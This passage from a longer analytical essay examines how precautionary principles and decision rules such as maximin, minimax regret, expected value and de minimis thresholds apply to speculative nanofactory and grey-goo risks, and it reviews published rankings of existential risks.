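The Rio and Wingspread versions suit dangers such as pollution, where the activity already exists and the doubt is about its effects. The harm from nanofactories is fairly easy to describe, but experts disagree about whether anyone can build one. The analyst therefore has to treat research as the activity, and doubt about feasibility as a gap in the causal chain from research to catastrophe. On this reading, a disputed technology easily meets both knowledge conditions. Treder (2003), in *Applying the Precautionary Principle to Nanotechnology*, thought the principle was designed for cases like grey goo, since scientists could not yet say whether it was theoretically possible. But meeting the Rio condition only removes one excuse for delay, and a government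 can still decline to act because no available measure is cost-effective.

Disputed feasibility also meets the condition that Taleb and colleagues set. A proof that nanofactories are impossible would show that they are safe, but any such proof might contain a mistake, so near-certainty is very hard to reach. Taleb and colleagues apply their rule even to probabilities that are "expected to be zero but have a non-zero uncertainty". They exclude harm that stays local, so they think nuclear power does not qualify. They also treat the risk from ordinary natural variation as practically zero because life has survived it for three billion years, a record that nanofactories lack.

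Steel's version requires a plausible mechanism. The encyclopedia describes a similar rule by the bioethicist David Resnik, who judges plausibility by criteria such as coherence with accepted theory and analogy with known cases. A threat can be plausible in this sense even if it almost certainly won't happen. The nanofactory probably meets this standard, because critics such as Richard Jones accept that it breaks no physical law. A free-living replicator made of rigid parts is more doubtful, since nobody has explained how it would feed itself.

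Gardiner's rule is harder to apply. Disagreement among experts makes the probability unreliable, which helps to meet the knowledge condition, but it also gives critics a reason to call the outcome unrealistic, which would exclude it. The philosopher Steve Clarke (2009) notes in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle* that Gardiner admits to little progress in separating realistic outcomes from unrealistic ones. Whether Sunstein's condition is met depends on the analyst, because someone willing to put even a rough probability on feasibility may no longer face the kind of uncertainty the rule is for.

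### A payoff table for early action

Suppose a government can start controlling nanofactory research now, at a loss of 5 units, or wait. If nanofactories are feasible and dangerous, early controls will prevent a catastrophe that would cause a loss of 100 units. These numbers are illustrative.

| Option | Nanofactories are impossible | Nanofactories are feasible and dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Act early | −5 | −5 |
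| Wait | 0 | −100 |

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of acting is −5 and the worst outcome of waiting is −100, so under maximin the government should act. The answer would be the same whether nanofactories had a 90 per cent chance of being feasible or a one-in-a-billion chance.

Ignoring probabilities like this can lead to absurd choices. Clarke cites an example from the economist John Harsanyi, in which you live in New York and can choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the better job means catching a plane, which might crash, so under maximin you should stay in New York.

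Another rule, minimax regret, is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. An option's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best option would have in the same circumstances. Acting has a regret of 5 units if nanofactories are impossible, and waiting has a regret of 95 if they are dangerous, so the government should act under this rule too.

The expected-value rule requires a probability of catastrophe. Acting costs 5 units for certain, while waiting has an expected cost of 100 units times that probability, so the government should act if the probability is above 5 per cent. The earlier starting estimate of the risk by 2056 was 0.5 per cent, which gives waiting an expected cost of half a unit. On that estimate, the controls are worth having only if they cost less than half a unit.

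The two rules that don't use probabilities can also lead to different choices. In an example by Sven Ove Hansson, which the encyclopedia reproduces, a lake seems to be dying. Some scientists think iron acetate would save it, some think it will recover anyway, and some think it will die whatever anyone does. The lake's death would do 12 units of harm, and the chemical would do 5 units of harm to animals that drink the water.

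The worst outcome is to add the chemical and still lose the lake, a total loss of 17, so under maximin people should leave the lake alone. But the largest regret from leaving it alone is 7, compared with 5 from adding the chemical, so under minimax regret they should add it. Hansson thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case, and so prefers maximin. Supporters of minimax regret answer that their rule gives some weight to the benefits people give up.

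### When the precaution causes the catastrophe

The first payoff table assumes that early action is safe. But suppose the government's precaution is a defensive programme in which researchers learn how to build nanofactories to protect people from them. If nobody else would have succeeded in building one, the programme may create the weapon it was meant to guard against.

| Option | Impossible | Feasible, and others would build it | Feasible, but only the programme would build it |
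|---|---|---|---|
| Act early | −5 | −5 | −105 |
| Wait | 0 | −100 | 0 |

The worst outcome of acting is now −105, slightly worse than the −100 for waiting. Under maximin the government should therefore now wait rather than act, but only because the programme costs 5 units. If the catastrophe were human extinction, that cost would hardly matter and the two options would tie. Minimax regret gives no better guidance, since the largest regret is 105 from acting and 95 from waiting. Sunstein's rule gives no answer because it does not cover a choice in which the worst cases are similar and the precaution is fairly cheap.

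Expected value still gives an answer, but it needs both the probability that others will cause the catastrophe and the probability that the programme will. The government should act only if the first is at least 5 percentage points higher than the second. If the probabilities are 8 per cent for others and 1 per cent for the programme, the expected loss is 6 units from acting and 8 from waiting. If the programme's probability rises to 4 per cent, the expected loss from acting rises to 9 units, which is more than the 8 from waiting.

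The atomic bomb is a real example. Fear of a German bomb helped to start the American project, but if Popp and colleagues are right, Germany could not have built a uranium bomb during the war. The American project, which began partly as a precaution, was the only one that succeeded. It continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, when its original purpose was gone. Some of the physicists thought the work should perhaps stop, but Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, argued for continuing.

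A ban can cause a catastrophe too. If a nanofactory were the only way to stop a terrible disease, the last column would contain −105 for banning it and 0 for allowing it, which gives the same table. Ordinary lost benefits affect the rules differently. Suppose the last column instead describes a safe nanofactory worth 200 units, and a ban loses 5 units whatever happens. Under maximin the government should ban the nanofactory, because allowing it might still lose 100 units. Under minimax regret it should allow it, because the largest possible regret comes from banning a safe nanofactory, which would leave the government 205 units worse off than allowing it.

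### Bill Joy's call to give up the technology

In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in Wired magazine that people should stop developing the most dangerous new technologies and limit "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He called this relinquishment and had genetics, nanotechnology and robotics in mind.

Joy's concern about nanotechnology rose and fell with his view of its feasibility. In 1989 he told a nanotechnology conference that scientists could not ignore ethical issues. Then conversations with physicists convinced him that the technology might not work, or at least not soon, and he turned to other projects. In 1999 Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics was now practical. Joy reread *Engines of Creation*, decided the dangers were greater than Drexler had thought, and predicted that the breakthrough to assemblers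 would probably come within 20 years.

Joy treated progress in molecular electronics as evidence that a machine could build things by positioning reactive molecules. This was weak evidence, because molecular electronics is a different technology, which uses single molecules as parts of a circuit. He may still have been right to stop relying on the physicists, who had given him two separate reasons not to worry: the technology might be impossible, and it was far off.

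Joy's argument against defences is stronger. Drexler had proposed an active shield, a kind of immune system for the biosphere that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy answered that the shield might attack the biosphere itself, and that developing such defences would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they were meant to counter. The last column of the second payoff table represents this case.

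But Joy did not test relinquishment as severely. His main precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which came before the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet Union signed the convention but secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. Joy admitted that checking compliance would be difficult, especially when forbidden research looks like legitimate commercial work, and that inspections would reduce privacy and freedom. CBN's project suggests he was right about the difficulty, since it ran for years while the field looked inactive in the scientific literature.

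*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply to Joy published within weeks, called relinquishment unrealistic and accused him of ignoring earlier work. Lin-Easton (2001) took the debate to environmental lawyers in an article comparing nanoscientists' own proposals for managing the risks with the precautionary principle.

Treder, who worked at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, objected that a permanent worldwide ban would be unenforceable, because armies would want the technology and many other fields would be developing the tools for it. He separated a strict form of the precautionary principle, which forbids any action that might be risky, from an active form, which requires people to look for the least risky option. He argued that the strict form ignores the risks of doing nothing. Pressing problems might go unsolved, less responsible people might develop the technology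 first, and the rest of the world might understand it too poorly to respond.

Treder concluded that the safest choice was a single development programme, whose products many people could use under restrictions. In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, Phoenix and Treder (2003) proposed a fairly large, self-contained nanofactory under central control, which they thought would pose no inherent danger.

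Their plan for a single programme makes sense if somebody will build a nanofactory anyway. Treder expected the skills to build one to be common within a few decades at most. But if only a large, coordinated project could succeed, as Drexler's complaints about neglect suggest, the programme would create most of the danger. So the choice between Joy's plan and Treder's depends partly on how hard nanofactories are to build, and neither writer had good evidence about that.

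### The charge of paralysis

Clarke's *Future Technologies, Dystopic Futures and the Precautionary Principle* (2005) argues that versions of the precautionary principle strong enough to justify serious restrictions on a speculative technology give contradictory advice, while weaker versions do not justify the restrictions.

His 2009 chapter explains the contradiction. A strong precautionary principle forbids an activity if its worst case is bad enough and there is even a small doubt about its safety. But precautions have bad worst cases too. In Manson's example, the United States considers cutting carbon emissions to prevent a climate disaster, but the cuts might cause an economic depression, then chaos and dictatorship. The principle would forbid both cutting emissions and not cutting them. Sunstein makes a similar point about drugs, since strict testing may protect patients from a dangerous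 drug but delay one that would have saved lives.

Clarke thinks people overlook this because they apply the principle to one action at a time, and usually to whichever danger comes to mind most easily. Grey goo comes to mind more easily than a mistake at a defensive laboratory.

In a 2006 paper on nanotechnology, John Weckert and James Moor tried to resolve the contradiction by arguing that a duty not to cause harm is generally stronger than a duty to do good, and that a duty to avert harm from one's own past actions falls between the two. On this view, a government should not build a defensive nanofactory that might cause a catastrophe, even if it then fails to prevent a catastrophe that others cause.

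Clarke objects that the duties on each side are often of the same kind. If the government's own past research has made the weapon easier to build, for example, it may have a duty to avert the resulting harm as well as not to cause more. A stronger duty can also be outweighed. Clarke imagines a well-meaning passer-by who is about to set off a bomb by accident. Knocking him out with a rock would harm an innocent person, but it would save many lives and seems justified. When millions of lives are at stake on both sides, the probabilities seem likely to matter more than the type of duty.

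Gardiner's rule avoids the contradiction because it compares options, but it applies to few cases. It requires that the probabilities be unreliable, that the outcomes considered be realistic, that the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes, and that people care relatively little about gains above the guaranteed minimum. Clarke considers the last condition the most restrictive. A complete ban on nanofactories doesn't meet it, because nanofactories might provide cheap goods and better medicine. A small monitoring programme meets it much more easily, because few people would miss what the money would otherwise buy.

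Steel's requirement of proportionality seems the most useful answer to the contradiction. It requires a precaution to be consistent, meaning that the version of the principle that justifies it must not also forbid it. Among consistent precautions, people should choose the less costly ones. A defensive nanofactory fails the consistency test because it could plausibly cause a catastrophe. Searching patents and government grants for signs of progress passes because it could not plausibly cause one.

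Beyleveld and Brownsword agree with critics that a general precautionary principle is irrational if it ignores what people would lose. They defend a narrower rule for what they call extreme uncertainty, when experts can say only that the probability is somewhere between 0 and 1. Under this rule, regulators should compare the mistakes they could make under each option and avoid the less acceptable one. As an example, Beyleveld and Brownsword imagine that regulators knew almost nothing about volcanic ash when an Icelandic volcano erupted in 2010. Grounding aircraft unnecessarily would have been a nuisance, but letting them fly and crash would have been much worse.

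Not intervening can be the precautionary choice under this rule if losing a technology's benefits would be the worse mistake. However, the rule does not settle what to do in the second payoff table, where either choice could lead to a catastrophe.

### The charge of incoherence

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson published a proof that the precautionary principle conflicts with other reasonable requirements for making decisions. In Boyer-Kassem's account, the four requirements are roughly these:

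- If one action is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, and the fatal outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely, choose the other action.
- If a good outcome becomes less likely and a less good one more likely, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome can exactly make up for it.
- Never prefer an action to one that does at least as well in all circumstances.
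- Put all the available actions in a consistent order of preference.

Peterson proved that no one can satisfy all four conditions at once, and he attributed the conflict to the first. A "fatal" outcome here is any outcome bad enough to call for precaution.

Boyer-Kassem accepts the proof but rejects its assumptions. One problem is that the requirements compare lists of possible outcomes, but many people think precaution matters most when nobody can list them all. Damage to the ozone layer, for instance, was a surprise.

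Another reply is that the second requirement treats fatal and ordinary outcomes as things people can trade against each other, which supporters of precaution often deny, so it is unsurprising that the two ideas conflict. This reply may save the principle as a rule about what to forbid, but it does not help much in deciding how to spend a budget, because a funder who pays for asteroid defence instead of roads has already traded an ordinary benefit for a small reduction in a fatal risk.

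Boyer-Kassem's best objection is that Peterson's first requirement depends only on the most likely fatal outcome of each action. He imagines a team that can repair a leaking nuclear plant in two ways. Suppose one method would kill the team in a single situation that has a 10 per cent chance, and the other would kill it in five separate situations with about a 4 per cent chance each. The requirement favours the second method because 4 is less than 10, but any sensible supporter of precaution would reject that choice because the method's total risk is about 20 per cent.

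An analyst could easily make the same mistake with nanofactories. If a list has separate entries for the microscope route, the protein route and several others, each may look too unlikely to worry about even if the combined probability is substantial.

### Innovation and incomplete knowledge

Critics also say that precaution would stop useful inventions. Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, replies that precaution is a reason to intervene but does not determine how severe the intervention should be. It can lead to bans, but also to monitoring, licences or rules about who pays for damage. Holding back one technology may also help another, just as opposition to nuclear power helps renewable energy.

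A funder could similarly favour nanofactories whose small parts cannot copy themselves, the kind Phoenix and Drexler recommended. But this reply works only where a good alternative exists. If nanofactories were the only way to do something important, restricting them would mean losing that benefit.

Critics complain that words such as "serious" and "irreversible" are vague. Stirling answers that legal principles such as proportionality are vague too, and that people make them usable by developing detailed methods. He regards precaution mainly as a way of investigating a decision, not as a formula for making it. This view is also his best answer to the charge that precaution leads to paralysis. He wants people to examine every option, including doing nothing, with the same care. This would produce contradictions if precaution were a strict ban on anything risky, but as a method of investigation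 it produces a fuller comparison.

Stirling distinguishes ambiguity from risk, uncertainty and ignorance, the other three kinds of incomplete knowledge. Under ambiguity, people disagree about what the outcomes are or which ones matter. For example, they might disagree about whether it would be good for a nanofactory to replace most factory jobs.

He strongly objects to reducing all of this to one probability, because doing so lets powerful institutions present their own assumptions as science. His objection is another reason to report the range and the arguments beside the single number used for ranking, but it doesn't justify dropping the number, because without it nobody could inspect the judgement behind the budget.

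Some of Stirling's advice is useful whatever the analyst thinks about numerical risk estimates. He recommends looking for gaps in knowledge, keeping the assessment independent of people with a financial interest, and examining the claimed benefits as carefully as the risks. An independent assessment would be especially valuable for mechanosynthesis, where one company has produced most of the recent evidence.

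### Which rules can order a list

Taleb and colleagues give the clearest reason for treating catastrophe as a special case. Someone who keeps accepting small risks of ruin will eventually be ruined, even if each risk seems reasonable alone. This argument applies to many disputed technologies taken together. If a society ignored 100 unrelated technologies, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing ruin, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63 per cent. The argument does not apply to a single disputed technology over time, since a nanofactory that is impossible this year will be impossible next year too.

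However, their rule cannot rank those technologies. They treat the harm from ruin as infinite because it is permanent. Any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is still infinity, so a technology with a 50 per cent chance of ending humanity and one with a chance of one in a billion come out equally bad. Any precaution that might itself cause ruin comes out just as bad. To rank these dangers, the analyst has to treat the harm from ruin as very large but finite, and the method then becomes ordinary expected value.

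Maximin ranks risks only by how bad their worst case is, so grey goo that consumed all life would rank above nuclear war, however doubtful its feasibility. The analyst could exclude unrealistic dangers first, but then a small change in the evidence could take the top-ranked technology off the list entirely.

Minimax regret ranks actions instead of dangers, and the ranking of two actions can depend on which other actions are available. Under this rule, acting is better than waiting in the first payoff table. But suppose there were also a reckless third option that would gain 200 units if nanofactories are impossible and lose 1,000 if they are dangerous. The largest regret would then be 205 from acting and 200 from waiting, so waiting would be better, although neither option has changed. A funder should not rely on a ranking that an obviously bad proposal can reverse.

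Expected value is therefore the most suitable of these rules for ordering the list. Precaution can still help with close decisions. Beyleveld and Brownsword suggest a method for when experts can give only a range of probabilities. The regulator considers whether it would be worse to wrongly believe the optimistic end of the range or the pessimistic end, and avoids the worse mistake.

Suppose that controls on nanofactories are safe and would cost half a unit. At the starting risk of 0.5 per cent, the expected cost of waiting is also half a unit, so acting and waiting have equal expected value. But the earlier range for that risk was 0.1 to 1.75 per cent. Acting wastes 0.4 units if the true risk is 0.1 per cent, while waiting loses 1.25 units if it is 1.75 per cent. Waiting could therefore be the larger mistake, so the government should act.

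## Deciding how small a probability still counts

Ranking dangers by expected value can put any danger at the top of the list, however improbable, if the imagined harm is large enough. Imagining more harm is easy, so the analyst needs a way to decide which dangers to consider at all.

A one in a billion chance of killing all eight billion people alive has an expected toll of eight deaths. Including such a risk would hardly distort a ranking in which other expected tolls are far larger. If a nanofactory had a 0.5 per cent chance of killing 10 million people, for example, its expected toll would be 50,000.

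The result changes if the analyst also counts people who would never be born. Kent made a crude estimate by assuming that about 10 billion people at a time, each living for 100 years, could occupy the Earth for another billion years. Extinction would then mean the loss of about 10¹⁷ lives. A one-in-a-billion chance of it would have an expected loss of 100 million lives, or 2,000 times the nanofactory's toll.

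Even if we count future generations, the strangest scenario need not rank first, because nuclear war or a pandemic might also cause extinction, with a much higher probability, and the same future would be lost. Ranking becomes harder when one scenario has larger stakes than the others. For example, some physicists considered whether a collider might trigger a change in empty space that would eventually destroy all ordinary matter in the universe. If that included a trillion planets like ours, a 1 in 10²¹ chance of this happening would be as bad as a one in a billion chance of losing only the Earth.

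### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, after Pascal's wager. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents it as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay ten times its contents the next day. Pascal puts the chance that he will repay at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents. Pascal replies that the larger promise is much harder to believe.

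The mugger then claims to have magical powers. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has them and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. The expected gain is 100 happy days, compared with the one Pascal would give up, so he hands over the wallet.

Pascal's earlier reply suggests lowering the probability as the promise grows, but this defence works only if the probability falls at least as fast as the promise rises. Yudkowsky's original post, *Pascal's Mugging*, explains why it might not. Some formal versions of Occam's razor make a hypothesis less probable the longer its description is, but a huge number can be described in a few symbols. In a notation for very large numbers, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high.

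The argument also works without magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub justifies asking for a pint by citing plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action could affect it. Someone seeking money to study a far-fetched technology could argue the same way.

### The case for fanaticism

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines fanaticism as the view that, for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, some finite benefit is so large that a gamble with that probability of gaining it is better than the certain benefit. In Wilkinson's example, you can spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly save one life, or on research that has a minute chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future. Expected value favours the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

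Most people find it absurd to let a tiny chance of an enormous outcome decide a choice, but this is hard to avoid. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years. He then offers 100 years at 99.9 per cent of that probability, and so on. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and barely lowers the probability of getting it, so each seems worth taking. After 50,000 trades, your chance of getting any extra life is about 2 in 10²².

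There are three ways to respond:

- Accept the final ticket, which is fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness.
- Refuse one of the trades, although it offers a vastly larger reward for a tiny extra risk. They call this timidity.
- Deny transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Timidity has strange results. One way to justify it is to put an upper limit on the value of happy years. Suppose 10 billion happy years comes very close to that limit. You might then choose a 50% chance of 10 billion happy years over a 50% chance of 10⁸⁰, because losing the second gamble would bring one extra second of misery. A limit on the value of the whole world would make ending extreme poverty on Earth today almost worthless if distant galaxies had contained enough happiness long ago.

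Ignoring probabilities below a threshold is another form of timidity. A chance just above the threshold of saving one life would count for more than a chance just below it of saving 10⁸⁰ lives. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argues that completely rejecting fanaticism conflicts with three plausible claims: preferences should not be circular, a minimal dominance principle holds, and any outcome could be better or worse.

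Wilkinson also doubts that our dislike of fanaticism is good evidence against it, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict when the fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when it had a 1 in a million chance.

But fanaticism also has serious drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas show that, on weak assumptions, a reckless person must prefer any chance, however small, of an infinite reward to any finite reward. The same reasoning applies to harm, so an analyst who accepted it would have to rank any scenario with a possible infinite loss above nuclear war.

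These arguments make it hard to justify ignoring every small probability on principle. However, they concern choices where the probabilities and rewards are given. Beckstead and Thomas acknowledge that in practice we would start to worry whether our evidence was reliable. An analyst considering a far-fetched technology may not know whether its probability is 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻²⁰, or whether a proposed precaution would raise or lower it.

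### Where to put a threshold

Regulators often use a de minimis threshold, a probability below which they ignore a risk. In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) argue that no such threshold belongs in a theory of rational choice.

One difficulty is where to set the threshold. People have proposed 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, but nobody has explained why a risk just above either figure should matter when one just below it does not. The philosopher Martin Peterson prefers a vague limit, and writes that nobody seems to doubt that a lifetime risk of 10⁻¹² is negligible. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that this depends on how many people face the risk. If each of the 10¹⁷ future people in Kent's estimate faced it, about 100,000 would die.

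Other proposals avoid choosing a number. One would let regulators ignore a risk that is no greater than the natural risk of the same kind, but some natural risks, such as radon gas, are dangerous. Another would let them ignore a risk if nobody could later detect its effects, but deaths can go undetected. In Sven Ove Hansson's example, a substance that raises the chance of a fatal disease from 10 to 10.5 per cent kills as many people as one that raises it from almost zero to 0.5 per cent. Only the second leaves identifiable victims, because chance variation hides the deaths caused by the first.

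A bigger difficulty is that small risks add up. Suppose a chemical gives each person a 1 in 10 million chance of dying, and regulators ignore anything below 1 in a million. In a town of 1,000 people, the chemical would probably kill nobody, but if everyone in the world were exposed, it would kill about 800 people. To avoid this, regulators would have to consider everyone who will ever face the risk, together with all the other chemicals they may approve. Nobody can do that, and trying would create the kind of work the threshold was meant to save.

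The way an analyst divides up a danger can also move it across the threshold. Suppose the analyst ignores any catastrophe with a probability below 1 in 1,000. The starting estimate for nanofactories was 0.5 per cent by 2056, or 1 in 200, which is above the threshold. If the analyst lists ten equally likely routes to a nanofactory separately, each has a risk of 1 in 2,000 and all ten are ignored. Dividing the risk by year has the same effect, because the average for each of thirty years is about 1 in 6,000. Merging can instead lift small risks above the threshold, since a hundred unrelated inventions with a risk of 1 in 20,000 each would together be about as dangerous as the nanofactory.

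A threshold can even lead to a plainly worse choice. Lundgren and Stefánsson imagine two playground paints that are identical except that one slightly raises the risk of cancer in children with a very rare condition. If officials completely ignore that risk, they have no reason to prefer the safer paint. Using tiny risks to break ties would avoid this mistake but would not help with the other problems.

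The de minimis principle, which ignores risks below some probability threshold, still has defenders. Aven and Seif consider it useful for handling risk in practice, and Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) respond to them in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*. Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, replaces the probability threshold with one based on how abnormal an event would be. For example, a particular lottery ticket is very unlikely to win, but its winning would not be abnormal, because some ticket usually does. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) object to this version in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, and Smith replies in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. Abnormality seems hard to apply to technologies whose feasibility is disputed, since experts who disagree about the chemistry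 would also disagree about whether a working nanofactory would be abnormal.

### Why precautionary rules run into the same problem

Most supporters of precautionary rules accept that some ordinary benefits are worth a small increase in catastrophic risk. Their rules must therefore let people ignore either small differences in risk or risks below a threshold. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson, 2018) proves that each approach conflicts with another reasonable requirement. The proofs need only comparisons of likelihood, not numerical probabilities.

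One possible rule overlooks small differences in probability. It requires us to reject a plan only if that plan is at least 1 percentage point more likely than another to cause the same catastrophe.

1. Plan A has a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe.
2. Plan B has a 2.4 per cent chance but brings much better medicine, so B is at least as good as A.
3. Plan C has a 2.8 per cent chance and brings further benefits, so C is at least as good as B.
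4. Plan D has a 3.2 per cent chance and still more benefits, so D is at least as good as C.
5. By transitivity, D is at least as good as A.
6. But D is 1.2 points riskier than A, so under the rule A is better than D.

The rule, transitivity and the assumption that benefits can make up for a small extra risk cannot all hold. Peterson's earlier proof required the benefit to balance the risk exactly, which critics thought unreasonable when nobody can measure either. Stefánsson requires only that the benefit be large enough to make up for the risk.

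A rule with a fixed threshold might require us to reject a plan if its chance of catastrophe is above 1 per cent and the alternative's is below. Suppose two unrelated technologies each have a 0.6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and each has benefits that make up for this risk. Each is worth approving on its own, but together their risk is about 1.2 per cent, so under the rule we must prefer approving neither to approving both. This conflicts with the principle that an option at least as good as another in every part is at least as good overall, provided the parts do not affect each other.

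In practice, regulators therefore cannot safely judge technologies one at a time. In Stefánsson's example, a planner would have to consider together every chemical that farmers might ever want to use.

Supporters of precaution can avoid the proofs' conclusion by refusing all trade-offs between catastrophic risks and ordinary benefits, but Stefánsson finds that too implausible to discuss seriously. They can also reject one of the other requirements. Daniel Steel, whose version of the principle requires a plausible mechanism, told Stefánsson that he thinks the results show which requirements to give up. The proofs do not apply when nobody can compare likelihoods at all, though Stefánsson thinks this almost never happens.

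Expected value meets all these requirements if harms and benefits simply add up. But without a limit on how bad an outcome can be, it leads back to fanaticism.

### Setting the standard before seeing the estimate

Kent wanted people to agree on an acceptable risk of catastrophe well before anyone assessed a particular experiment, with help from experts who had no stake in the experiment. In the collider debate, physicists calculated a limit on the risk and then called it safe without comparing it with any existing standard.

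He showed how widely the possible standards differ. British guidance on nuclear waste required operators to keep reducing certain risks until they were below 1 in a million a year, for accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people. If that is the limit for an accident that kills about five people, a consistent limit for one that kills six billion is about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Including future generations lowers it to about 10⁻²².

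Some people involved in collider policy discussed a much looser standard, the "asteroid test", under which an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent was not persuaded, arguing that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year would get little sympathy for pointing out that everyone dies eventually.

The strictest of these standards is 10 trillion times lower than the loosest, so someone who has already seen an estimate can easily find a standard that makes it look acceptable or alarming. Kent's advice about timing seems right even for people who reject his figures.

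A threshold of 10⁻¹⁵ a year would exclude hardly any disputed technologies, so it is of little use for deciding which ones to list. Nobody could show that a nanofactory's risk is below that threshold, because the chance of a flaw in the argument would be far larger. The same is true of almost any imaginable technology.

### An evidential entry test

A better approach is to decide entry by the evidence for a danger instead of its estimated probability. Before making any estimates, the analyst could require that:

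- someone has stated a mechanism, meaning the steps that lead from the technology to the harm
- no step contradicts well-established physics
- there is some reason to think the harm is likelier if we do nothing than if we take a particular action.

The last condition is that a tiny probability should affect a decision only if the decision changes it in a known direction. The mugger's offer fails this condition because Pascal has no good reason to think that paying makes an enormous reward more likely. Pascal could just as easily imagine a being who rewards people for refusing.

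This test also avoids some problems with thresholds. Listing ten routes to a nanofactory separately does not remove any of them from the list, because each still has a mechanism. And nobody can get a scenario onto the list just by raising its estimated death toll.

| Scenario | Stated mechanism | Conflict with known physics | Reason to think acting would help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanofactories make weapons | Factories copy themselves and produce weapons cheaply | None known | Yes, for monitoring | Enters |
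| Grey goo | Partial | None known | Yes, for avoiding free-living designs | Enters provisionally |
| An unspecified nanotechnology accident destroys all life in the galaxy | None | Nobody can check | None | Stays off |

The nanofactory passes fairly easily if the proposed action is monitoring, but not clearly if it is a defensive programme that might create the danger. The analyst should therefore name the action as well as the technology.

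Grey goo is a closer case. Bacteria show that physics allows free-living replicators of some kind, but the proposed mechanism is incomplete because nobody can explain how a rigid machine would feed itself. The ranking can include grey goo provisionally, since avoiding such designs would take little effort and would plausibly reduce the chance of an accident. It should exclude a version that consumed the biosphere within days without anyone noticing, because people would detect the heat.

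The galactic accident stays off the ranking however many lives are supposedly at stake, because without a mechanism nobody can tell whether funding nanotechnology research would make it more or less likely. If someone proposes a mechanism, the analyst should reconsider it. Physicists at Los Alamos could investigate whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere because they had a particular reaction in mind.

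The test will admit some false dangers and exclude some real ones. Polywater would have entered the list in 1969, because F. J. Donahoe had described how it might spread and careful handling would have helped if he was right. That would have done little harm, since a danger on the list can still rank low. A warning about atomic bombs in 1890 would have failed the test, because nobody had yet discovered radioactivity. Passing the test is therefore a reason to spend time on a danger, but failing it does not show that the probability is zero.

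Some extravagant scenarios will still pass. Wilkinson's research project has a mechanism of sorts, and the universe could conceivably have the structure it requires. To stop such cases from dominating the list, the analyst can treat human extinction as the worst possible outcome and give it the same finite severity whatever causes it. This is a form of timidity, because it ignores any harm beyond extinction. But this omission seems minor for a list of risks to humanity, and without the limit, whoever imagined the largest disaster would decide the order.

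## Producing the ranking

Several people have published rankings that cover molecular nanotechnology, and its position has ranged from first to unranked. Most of these rankings include no separate figure for feasibility, so a reader cannot tell how much its position reflects doubt about whether the technology is feasible.

### What published rankings did with nanotechnology

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) listed 11 ways intelligent life from Earth might suddenly die out, roughly in order of how likely he thought each was. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, ahead of nuclear war, and a nanotechnology accident sixth. He gave no figure for any entry and meant the order mainly as a basis for discussion.

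Bostrom didn't estimate feasibility either. He wrote that mature nanotechnology "will enable" people to build robots the size of bacteria that copy themselves and feed on dirt or other organic matter. Nanotechnology's first place in his ranking therefore rested largely on these free-living replicators, which are much more doubtful than the nanofactory. He also feared an arms race between countries with nanotechnology.

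Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the guesses of people at a conference in Oxford that July. They had asked for the chance of various disasters before 2100, and these were the median answers:

| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
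| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

In the survey, nanotechnology weapons tied with AI as the most likely cause of extinction but ranked fifth as a cause of a million deaths. The survey had no question about feasibility. However, anyone who gave a 25 per cent chance that these weapons would kill a million people before 2100 must have thought it at least 25 per cent likely that somebody would build them by then.

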